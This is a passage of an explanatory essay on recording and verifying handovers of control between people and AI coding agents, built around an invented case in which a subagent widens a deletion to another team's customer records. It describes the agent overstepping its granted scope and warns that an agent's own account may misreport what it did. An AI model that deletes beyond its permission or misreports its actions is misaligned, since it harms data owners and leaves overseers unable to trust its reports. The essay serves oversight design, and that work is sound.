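The scope fields show where the task changed. They also lead an investigator to the platform team, which would not appear in a log of the evening's messages. For this to work, the record needs to identify the grant, who made it and why.

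At 22:10, the record would count partly against the developer, who had no deadline and could safely refuse. It would also count against whoever designed the request, because the phone showed the command as part of an approved plan and omitted the two facts most likely to raise doubts. A log of only the command, the answer and the time would not show whether the display had named the other team, or whether the developer had ten seconds or all night to answer.

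An entry in the "acknowledgement" field should mean that the person knew the decision was theirs, so a delivery receipt from the phone is not enough. Pilots acknowledge an exchange of controls by repeating a fixed phrase. Opening a request is weaker evidence than a spoken phrase, and even the phrase does not prove that someone understands the situation.

"Information shown" should preserve the display as it appeared, including anything the developer had to scroll down to see. If the program reconstructs the display later from the command and the database, the record may contain facts that were never on the screen. An investigator would then judge the developer by information the developer did not have.

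If nobody has altered the record, it gives an investigator the facts for judging what a person should have known and how much blame they deserve, but it still cannot establish either one.

### How much to record

The driving recorder needs little storage because it records changes instead of the whole drive. A note in Regulation 157 equates 2,500 time stamps with six months of use, or about 14 a day. When the recorder is full, new entries replace the oldest.

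A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in an evening, but far fewer change who decides. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, the agent stopped to ask the user only 3 times. A program could write a full handover record for each such request, change of mode, and delegation to a subagent. Every other action would need only a reference to the handover under which it ran. An investigator could then follow the reference from the deletion command back to the 22:10 approval without reading the whole log.

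The text fields would take little space. If each record used 2 kilobytes and a developer had 50 handovers a day, the records would take up 25 megabytes in a year of 250 working days. Saved screen images would take much more, as would the instructions and files that the agents exchanged. Engineers also have to build the record into every tool that can pass on a task, and a detailed history of how quickly people answer can become a way to monitor staff.

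Keeping a few records for longer may be more useful than keeping everything for a short time. If the company in the invented case erased all its logs after six months, it might still have a record of the developer's approval but not of the platform team's older decision to grant the credentials. A record of a permission therefore needs to last at least as long as the permission, plus enough time to investigate anything done with it.

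### Changes that leave no event

An event log misses any change that the software does not treat as an event. In the earlier example, a colleague edited a test script that the developer had told the agent to always allow. The permission itself did not change, so the program had nothing to record. If the permission record included a fingerprint of the script, the program could detect the edit at the next run and ask for permission again.

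Other changes happen inside the agent's conversation. If Claude Code loses a limit the user set when it shortens a long conversation, the limit stops applying in practice, though nobody lifted it. Claude Code could log each time it shortens a conversation, but it would also have to check whether a limit had been lost, which is harder.

A person can also lose control without any change in the software. The developer's phone battery may run out after they leave their desk, or a colleague with the only password may go on holiday. The log would still list them as the person to ask. For a similar problem in cars, Regulation 157 requires the car to check repeatedly that the driver is available and to record a transition demand if they are not. A coding agent could check less often, testing whether the person can be reached only before any step that might need them.

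Gaps in the log are also a problem, because an investigator may not know whether nothing changed or the program failed to record a change. The driving recorder partly solves this. If it stored no event in the 30 seconds before a serious crash, investigators must still be able to retrieve the last time the automated system switched on or off during that trip. A coding agent's program could do the same by recording the current mode, the person in charge and the limits in force with every high-risk action. At 22:10, that would have added a few lines to the log, including the limit "our team's records only".

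## Verifying a handover record

After the deletion in the invented case, the developer, the platform team and the agent's supplier would each have a reason to dispute the handover record. An entry stating that the developer approved the deletion at 22:10 makes four separate claims:

- The developer, and not someone or something else, gave the approval.
- The developer had the authority to give it.
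- The record is complete, and nobody has altered it.
- The developer was in a position to decide.

Cryptography can help check who acted, what authority they had and whether anyone has altered the record. Checking whether the developer was in a position to decide requires a different kind of test.

### Who acted

A digital signature ties a message to a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. A program uses the private key and the exact text to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If someone changes a single character of the text, the check fails.

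A valid signature proves that someone used the private key, but not who. If the developer's unlocked phone signs approvals automatically, a colleague who picks it up can produce a valid signature. The signature should also cover the exact command, so that nobody can attach the approval to a different command. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol similarly ties a user's signed authorisation for a purchase to the contents of the transaction.

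Often an agent has no login of its own and uses a person's. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, compares this to giving someone else your password. The agent's actions then look the same as the person's in every log. In the invented case, the 21:50 handover would appear in the log as the developer's, though the developer had already left. NIST, the US standards agency, says agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates them.

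In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) give each agent a decentralised identifier, which comes from the agent's own public key and needs no central registry. To prove its identity, the agent signs a message that the other party has just chosen. They point out that a hash of the agent's model, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's data, would be the same for all agents that run the same release.

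The identifier stays the same even if someone secretly swaps the model behind it. Ramil and colleagues suggest watching for changes in behaviour, such as how quickly the agent responds or how often it refuses. In their example, an agent that should respond within 200 milliseconds takes 220, which could mean a swapped model or just a busy server. They acknowledge that a swap with small enough effects would escape detection.

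### Who had authority

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that the person has permitted the action. The paper's design builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without their airline password. The design uses three tokens, signed pieces of data that a program presents as proof.

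| Token | What it contains |
|---|---|
| User ID token | Who the person is |
| Agent ID token | Which agent this is, and optionally what it can and cannot do |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the scope of the permission, when it expires and how to check for cancellation |

The person signs the delegation token. Because it refers to one particular agent, a different agent can't use it.

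The agent ID token can also prevent a handover to an agent that lacks the necessary abilities. South and colleagues describe a physician's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the physician's credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full records, including a video assessment, but the agent can read only text. It makes a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the agent had presented a token listing this limitation, the portal could have referred the video to a person for review.

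Ramil and colleagues use a similar credential, which names the owner, the agent, the permission and the time window. For example, Alice allows an agent to make trades of up to $50,000 between two dates. Before each trade, a program checks that Alice owns the agent, that the permission exists and is within its dates, and that Alice has not cancelled it.

If Alice cancels just as the agent submits a trade, the outcome depends on which the system confirms first. Ramil and colleagues propose a waiting period before large trades that is longer than the system takes to confirm a cancellation. Any cancellation Alice submits before the waiting period starts will then take effect in time.

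### Following one credential down the chain

Suppose the database in the invented case accepts only requests with a delegation credential. The platform team's credentials still cover both teams' records, but this time the developer passes on only part of that authority.

| Time | From | To | Permitted actions | Records covered | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Platform team | Developer | Read, change and delete | Both teams' records | End of the year |
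| 21:20 | Developer | Coding agent | Read and delete | The developer's team's records marked as unused | Midnight |
| 21:50 | Coding agent | Subagent | Read | The developer's team's records marked as unused | 22:30 |

Each grant has to fit inside the one before it. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) writes the rule as

scope(grant i + 1) ⊆ scope(grant i)

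where ⊆ means that everything in the first scope is also in the second.

The subagent then asks for all customer records not updated in two years. *AgentCap* (2026) describes how a system can check such a request. The system works back from the last grant to the first, checking that each signature is valid, that the scope has not grown and that nobody has cancelled the grant. One failure makes the whole chain invalid. The system repeats all these checks for every request, so if the developer cancelled the coding agent's grant at 22:00, the subagent would lose its access too.

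In this version, the chain is valid but does not cover the other team's records, so the database leaves them out regardless of the coding agent's instruction.

The protection depends on how the developer wrote the grant at 21:20. If its scope had been "customer records", every signature would have been valid and the deletion would have been permitted. Someone has to turn "our team's customer records that are no longer in use" into conditions a database can test. South and colleagues suggest having a language model draft these conditions and the person review them. The person may then approve the draft without reading it properly, as with any other approval prompt.

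Checking that one scope fits inside another can also be difficult. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for delegation chains. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. In its example, agent A lets agent B perform cart operations for an online shop, and B lets agent C check the stock of item 123. B's policy allows only actions called "cart_op" and C's allows only actions called "inventory_check", so read literally, C receives a permission that B never had, even though it looks like a narrower one. The programs need a shared definition of which permissions include which others.

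OAuth can already record who delegated to whom, but the server that issues the tokens writes that record alone. Under Liu and colleagues' draft, the server signs an entry for each delegation, and it is recommended but not required that the delegating agent sign it too. If both sign, neither can invent a delegation or later deny it.

Each entry may include a summary for people and a policy for machines. Signatures protect both from later changes, but the draft does not require the server to check that the two agree. A developer could therefore approve a summary that sounds accurate when the policy permits much more. The draft also recommends accepting a delegation time up to five minutes away from the server's clock, whereas the driving recorder must be accurate to within a second.

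The draft advises asking the user before a delegation that involves a new agent or a high-risk operation such as deleting data. The developer might therefore have learned about the subagent at 21:50, though that would have meant answering another prompt.

### Whether anyone has altered the record

Signatures protect individual entries, but someone could still remove one. A hash chain makes removal easier to detect by including each entry's fingerprint in the next entry. Here is a chain of three entries from the invented case, with made-up fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones.

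| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21:25: Developer turns on automatic approval | None | 4a9e |
| 2 | 21:50: Coding agent tells subagent to list "all customer records not updated in two years" | 4a9e | c317 |
| 3 | 22:10: Developer approves the deletion | c317 | 08db |

Suppose someone later adds "our team's" to entry 2 to make the instruction look correct. Entry 2's fingerprint changes to, say, 5f60, but entry 3 still contains c317. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will notice the mismatch.

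A person with full control of the log could replace c317 with 5f60 in entry 3 and recalculate its fingerprint, which might become e2b4. The chain would then be consistent again. To prevent this, the program needs to send the latest fingerprint to a store that the company's engineers can't change, perhaps at another company. If that store received 08db at 22:11, the rewritten log will not match it. The outside store needs only the fingerprint, so the log can stay private. But if the program sends a fingerprint only once an hour, someone can rewrite the entries added since the last fingerprint until the next one is sent.

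| Problem | How an investigator could detect it |
|---|---|
| Someone edits or removes entry 2 | Entry 3 no longer matches |
| Someone edits entry 2 and recalculates everything after it | The outside store has a different fingerprint |
| Someone removes entry 3, the last one | The outside store has a later fingerprint |
| The program never recorded the 21:50 instruction | The chain gives no sign of it |

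In the last case, the 22:10 entry would follow the 21:25 entry and every fingerprint would be correct, because a hash chain protects whatever the program wrote down, including any mistakes.

An investigator who suspects a missing entry has to compare the log with records kept by someone else. The database might have logged a search by the subagent, which would reveal the handover. Companies can also require handovers to be recorded before an agent acts, for example by having the database refuse any request that doesn't refer to a stored handover entry. UN Regulation 157 similarly prevents a driver from switching on a car's automated system unless the recorder is working. Such a rule would not help with changes inside the agent's conversation, such as a forgotten limit, because those can happen without a request to an outside system.

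### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

A simple way to get a record of a session is to ask the agent what it did. In the invented case, the coding agent might have answered, "I deleted our team's unused customer records." The subagent's list left out who owned each record, so the coding agent could have given this false answer with nothing in its conversation to contradict it.

A language model writes a handover summary the way it writes any other text, from whatever is in the conversation at the time. If the program has shortened the conversation, the model may fill a gap with something plausible. Text from an attacker may also have influenced the summary. Some Reddit users in Mittal and colleagues' study complained that agents reported actions they had never taken.

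Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that an agent's behaviour is not reliable evidence of the mental states that the same behaviour would suggest in a person. Their argument is conceptual, with no measurements, but it applies well to handover records. A colleague's statement that "I checked who owns these records" is some evidence that they looked, but when an agent writes the same sentence, an investigator should look for the database query. A signature would prove which agent wrote the sentence, but not that it is true.

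The main record should therefore come from the systems around the agent, such as the program that runs its commands and the database that carries them out. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which a separate program holds the credentials, checks each request against the agent's permissions and performs the operation. Because every operation goes through this program, the program can log each one without relying on the agent. The agent should not have permission to change that log.

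An agent's explanation is still worth keeping if the log labels it as the agent's statement. It may help an engineer work out why the agent widened the search, even though it can't prove what the agent did.

### Whether the person was in a position to decide

The fields for information shown, time available and means of intervention cover much of this question, but they can't show whether the developer was paying attention. Planting test items among people's real work is one way to find out how attentive they usually are.

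Airports test screeners with threat image projection. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener either that the threat they reported was a test or that they missed one. Because screeners can't know in advance which threats are real, they can be expected to look for real and inserted ones with equal care.

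The tests may also help people find real threats, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments with simulated baggage, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards, though people raised more false alarms when targets were common. These laboratory studies support the idea behind threat image projection, but they did not measure how many real weapons it helps screeners find.

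The tests take time because a screener who reports a fake threat has to look at the real bag again. Screeners can also learn to recognise the stored pictures. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend using a large, representative set of pictures and pooling results over enough tests for a proper statistical analysis.

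A company could plant harmful requests among a coding agent's permission prompts, as Anthropic did once per session in its study of professional testers. The program would have to block planted commands even if someone approved them. The number of tests also matters. If 1 in 100 prompts is a test, a developer who answers 50 prompts a day would see one test every two days on average.

| Period | Tests | Refused | Plausible range for the developer's true refusal rate |
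|---|---|---|---|
| A month (20 working days) | 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| A year (250 working days) | 125 | 100 | 72% to 86% |

After a month, the company would hardly know whether the developer was careful or careless. Even after a year, it would know only how the developer usually performs, and the approval at 22:10 might have been an exception. The results are more useful for comparing designs across many people, such as testing whether prompts that name the owner of the records lead to more refusals.

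Test prompts must also resemble real ones. If the tests always named the affected team but the real prompt at 22:10 did not, a developer could pass every test and still have had no way to spot the real danger. With software agents, frequent tests may also lead a developer to assume that a strange request is another test and approve it to see what happens. The testing program should therefore make refusal the right answer whether the request is a test or real, and explain this in advance.

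A program can also check what a person knows when they make a decision. The code hosting service GitHub requires people to type a repository's name before they delete it. Similarly, the program at 22:10 could have asked the developer which team owned the records. A correct answer would be evidence that the developer knew this at the time, but only if the answer wasn't shown next to the question, since people can copy words as mindlessly as Bainbridge's operators copied numbers. Answering also takes time and soon becomes routine, so such questions suit a few irreversible actions better than every prompt.

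### What is in use by late 2026

Digital signatures, hash chains and OAuth are established technologies, and some companies have applied them to agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that a site can check where they came from. Google Cloud ties each agent's identity to the environment it runs in, which makes stolen credentials useless elsewhere. For payments, *Provable Authority* lists Google's protocol, a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets shops verify agents. Companies may have developed these tools early for payments because merchants want proof before accepting an order.

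Delegation between agents is less developed. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write in *Who Governs the Machine?* that systems rarely use cryptography to verify the links in a chain of agents. Muruaga notes that OAuth's existing token exchange can record the chain but does not itself narrow the permissions at each step. *InterSAGE* (2026) compares several competing designs that would limit what a delegated agent can do and leave a chain that others can check. Another proposal, Liu and colleagues' draft, expires on 8 December 2026 unless they update it. It covers only single-line chains, so it does not yet handle an agent that receives authority from two sources.

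NIST is still working out what to recommend. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which raises basic questions such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, mentions more than 600 formal responses to the paper and a planned demonstration project. In November, however, the centre was still inviting comments on its project page and described a demonstration only as a possibility. NIST staff are also writing a series of articles on the subject, the second of which, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out in October. NIST (2026) issued final guidance in September, but it covers protecting login and access tokens in general.

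These efforts concern identity and authority. Liu and colleagues' format can link to a record of the user's original consent, but it has no field for what the user saw or how long they had to decide. For permission prompts, planted tests are still a research method, and a company using them would have to set its own rules for how often to test people and what to do with the results.

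## Making a handover readable

A signed record can settle a dispute months later, but the people in a handover need to know at the time who has control. Pilots and hospital doctors faced this problem long before software agents existed, and both have routines for it.

### Saying who has control

In a training aircraft, the instructor and the student each have a set of controls, so each may believe the other is flying. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, recommends a three-step exchange in *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995). To hand over, the instructor says, "You have the flight controls." The student replies, "I have the flight controls." The instructor then repeats the first phrase and looks to check that the student has them.

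A student pilot returning the controls keeps flying until the instructor has claimed them, so someone is always flying the aircraft. Electric Elves had no such exchange when an agent took a decision back from its user.

In an emergency, the instructor takes the controls first and announces it afterwards. The student then has to let go, but doesn't always. *You have the flight controls*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, describes an exam candidate whose hands and feet crept back to the controls after the other pilot had taken over.

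The FAA calls the exchange a proven procedure and says misunderstandings about who was flying have caused numerous accidents. It gives no figures for how many accidents the exchange prevents.

### Handing over a hospital patient

Two pilots can manage with a short phrase partly because they are looking at the same instruments. A doctor arriving for the night shift may know nothing about the patients. Many hospitals therefore use I-PASS, a scheme with five parts:

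- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
- **Patient summary:** what has happened so far and the current plan.
- **Action list:** what the next doctor has to do.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the next doctor repeats the main points back.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested I-PASS at nine hospitals that train children's doctors. Each hospital counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the scheme, and then counted them again for six months at the same time of year. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

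| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
| Harm that did not result from an error | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

Handovers still took roughly two and a half minutes per patient. The last row supports the scheme, because better communication should not reduce harm that no error caused. The doctors who classified each incident also didn't know whether it had happened before or after the change.

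But the study compared care before and after the change, with no group of hospitals that carried on as usual, so something else may have improved care. The nurses who collected the incidents knew which period they were in. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to none, which may partly reflect a change in recording. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant fall in errors, and without the hospital that improved most, the overall fall would have been about 17%. The hospitals also introduced workshops, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign along with the five-part scheme, so the study can't show which of these helped.

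Later results are mixed. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) describes a project at 32 hospitals where harm related to handovers fell by nearly half, according to the trainee doctors' own reports. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that written handovers were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications had not changed significantly. In a randomised trial in six Argentine children's intensive care units, handovers also improved, but preventable harm did not fall. *Physician inpatient handoffs* (2024), a review of attempts to improve handovers between doctors, identified four studies that measured deaths, none of which found a significant reduction.

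*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, examined ten studies of I-PASS, two of them randomised, and concluded that the scheme probably improves patient outcomes. Most of the evidence comes from teaching hospitals.

### What the two routines share

The pilots' exchange and I-PASS have several elements in common, which a coding agent's request could also include.

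| Element | Pilots | Hospital doctors | Coding agent's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named receiver | "You" | The next doctor, in person | The person entitled to decide |
| Current state | Visible to both | Severity and summary | What the agent has done and will do next |
| Open risks | Not in the phrase | Contingency plans | What could go wrong, and whether anyone can undo it |
| Read-back | "I have the flight controls" | Synthesis by receiver | The person states what they are deciding |
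| Explicit acceptance | The same phrase | Implied by the synthesis | A separate step from opening the request |

A read-back in the receiver's own words tests understanding better than the pilots' fixed phrase does. If the incoming doctor summarises a patient's case wrongly, the previous doctor can correct the mistake before going home.

### Mode indicators in cockpits

An autopilot usually hands over control by changing a short label on the main display, without any spoken exchange. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reviews studies that tracked pilots' eyes to find out whether they notice the change.

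In one study, professional pilots flew a simulated trip from Amsterdam to London during which the mode changed 418 times. They looked at the new mode label within 10 seconds in 47% of cases and within 20 seconds in another 13%. In the remaining 40% they never checked it. Pilots who were flying checked 56% of the changes and those who were monitoring checked 65%, so one crew member may see a change that the other misses. It made no significant difference whether a pilot or the automation had caused the change.

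Pilots often looked at a mode label without noticing that it was wrong. In another study, 20 experienced Boeing 747 pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the mode labels. The researchers displayed the wrong mode three times, and each time 10 to 12 of the pilots looked at it. Only one pilot noticed the error, on one occasion.

*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) describes another part of the same experiment, in which the aircraft was in a mode that would keep it from starting its descent. Four pilots made sure it was in the right mode. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label and did nothing.

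Pilots mostly watch the speed and altitude, which show what the aircraft is doing, instead of the label that shows which mode is controlling it. In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) tested a display that put a green border around the speed, altitude or heading when a mode change affected it. With the border, the 20 participants needed shorter looks to take in the display and reported less mental effort. They only watched recordings, so the experiment can't show whether the borders would lead pilots to correct a wrong mode.

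### Status lines, plans and summaries

Claude Code similarly shows its permission mode in a short line near the box where the developer types. A developer who is reading code or test results can easily miss that line, and cannot tell from the mode's name what will end it. A coding agent could follow Li and colleagues' design by marking each command that runs without approval and naming the rule that allowed it. The cockpit research makes this worth trying but does not show that it would work for developers.

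A plan gives the developer more information than a mode label, but it can go out of date. At 21:50 in the invented case, the plan still listed "our team's customer records" while the subagent was searching everyone's. The program could show the approved plan beside the agent's latest instruction and highlight the difference.

Summaries are the quickest to read but omit the most detail. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a concise result can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred. A summary drawn from the program's log, rather than the agent's own account, could list irreversible actions first.

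The 2026 experiments by Yan and Anthropic measured whether people stop an agent that goes too far, but neither changed the display while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much a clearer display would help.

### Rewriting the 22:10 request

The developer's phone showed a deletion command, labelled as part of the cleanup. The version below, with invented numbers, includes what the developer needed to know.

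| Part | Text on the phone |
|---|---|
| Decision | Delete 1,240 customer records? 930 belong to the billing team. |
| Scope | You approved deleting "our team's customer records that are no longer in use". This command goes further. |
| Owner | Your team: 310. Billing team: 930. No approval from billing on file. |
| Reversibility | The platform team can restore last night's backup. Today's changes would be lost. |
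| Reason for asking | The reviewer blocked the agent's last three actions. Tap to see why. |
| If you wait | Nothing will be deleted. There is no deadline. |
| What you take on | By approving, you confirm that the billing team has agreed. This covers one command. Automatic approval stays off. |
| Choices | Refuse. Ask the billing team. Approve. |

The most important facts come first because people answer quickly. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the developer could read about 32 words in eight seconds, which is enough for the decision and the first sentence about scope, but not the rest.

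The line about what the developer takes on names one fact that the developer can check, unlike a general statement such as "I accept responsibility for the agent's actions". A developer who hasn't asked the billing team has a clear reason not to approve. The line also separates the deletion from the return to automatic approval, whereas the original request combined them.

The program should fill in the owner and the number of records from the database, because the agent had lost track of both. If the database doesn't record an owner, the request should show "owner unknown", since a reader could mistake a blank for a good sign.

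Naming the records' owner also shows that the request went to the wrong person. The developer had no right to delete the billing team's records, however carefully they read the screen. A better program would send that part of the decision to the billing team and not let the developer approve it.

### Testing the new request

A company could randomly give some developers the old request and others the new one, then plant a harmful command that cannot run. Mumaw and Billman suggest taking the right action may be the best evidence of awareness, because it shows the person noticed the problem, understood it and responded. Time spent on the screen would be weaker evidence, as it was with the pilots who looked at the wrong mode.

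The right action for a harmless command is to approve it. If the new request raised refusals of harmful commands from 14% to 50% but also raised refusals of harmless ones from 3% to 45%, it would mainly have made people nervous, and they would soon learn to ignore it.

The test could be small. The company would need about 105 people in each group, each seeing one harmful command, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct refusals from 14% to 30%. Detecting a rise in mistaken refusals from 3% to 6% would take about 750 harmless requests per group, and more if the same people answered many of them.

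Some of the harmful commands should look routine and be wrong only because of who owns the data. They should also appear late in a long session, when developers are likely to be less attentive. Even a good result would not show that the company loses less data, since some hospitals improved their handovers without reducing harm. The company would have to count real incidents over a longer period to find that out.

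### Readers after the event

Other people may need to understand the handover later, but most of them don't need the full log. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who oversee single outputs as they happen, people who look for patterns and redesign the system, and compliance staff who enforce rules and contracts. Shi and DiFranzo add the people an action affects, who may never have used the agent.

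| Reader | Main question | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Billing team | What happened to our records? | Which records went, on whose authority, and how to get them back |
| Customer | Is my account wrong, and who will fix it? | A notice, the responsible organisation and a way to request a correction |
| Engineer | Why did the agent widen the search? | The exact instructions, blocked actions and tool results |
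| Auditor | Did the company follow its rules? | Permissions, the version of each rule, and the decisions people made |

Shi and DiFranzo recommend a separate view for each kind of reader, all linked to the same source record by one reference number. A customer could quote the number in a complaint, and the auditor could use it to find the relevant approval. Sharing the full log with everyone would expose other customers' data, and the auditor could not check a summary without more detail.

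### When the record is used against workers

Handover records also show how workers behave, because they contain the time of each request, how long the developer took to answer and what they chose. Developers often answer late in the evening. An employer could rank staff by these figures or search them for a reason to dismiss someone. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can change how people work, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance. Developers who know that the company times their answers might wait 30 seconds before tapping "approve", which would make the record less accurate without making anyone safer.

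A clear request can also become unfair evidence against the person who approved it. Suppose an employer sends a developer 200 well-written requests a day and expects prompt answers. After an accident, the log will contain a full warning and the developer's approval, but perhaps nothing about the workload, so clearer wording will make the developer look more careless. If the employer wrote the request mainly to protect itself, it has made the developer a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

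One reply is that a handover record with little detail can be worse for the developer, who could not prove what the phone had left out. If the record preserved what the phone displayed, the company would have to explain why the phone did not show who owned the records. This protects the developer only if they can see the handover record at the same time as their employer.

The record should also cover the employer's choices, such as the number of requests that day, the expected response time and who granted the credentials. Before holding the eight seconds against the developer, an investigator should compare it with how long colleagues took over similar requests. If most answered in six seconds, the problem is probably the requests or the workload.

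Companies can also limit who uses the records and for what. They could use totals across many people to improve the requests, and open one person's response times only to investigate a serious incident, logging who looked. A partial model is the approved US aviation programmes that collect data from routine flights, where the regulator generally cannot use the data to penalise an airline or its pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In the I-PASS study, 95% of the trainee doctors approached agreed to take part, even though it involved observers and recordings. But they could refuse, and the purpose was research.

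An employer that writes its own limits can also change them after an accident, so limits in a contract or in law protect workers better. Some data is better not collected at all. Tracking developers' eyes, for example, would do little to prove that they read each request, since the pilots looked straight at the wrong mode without noticing the error.
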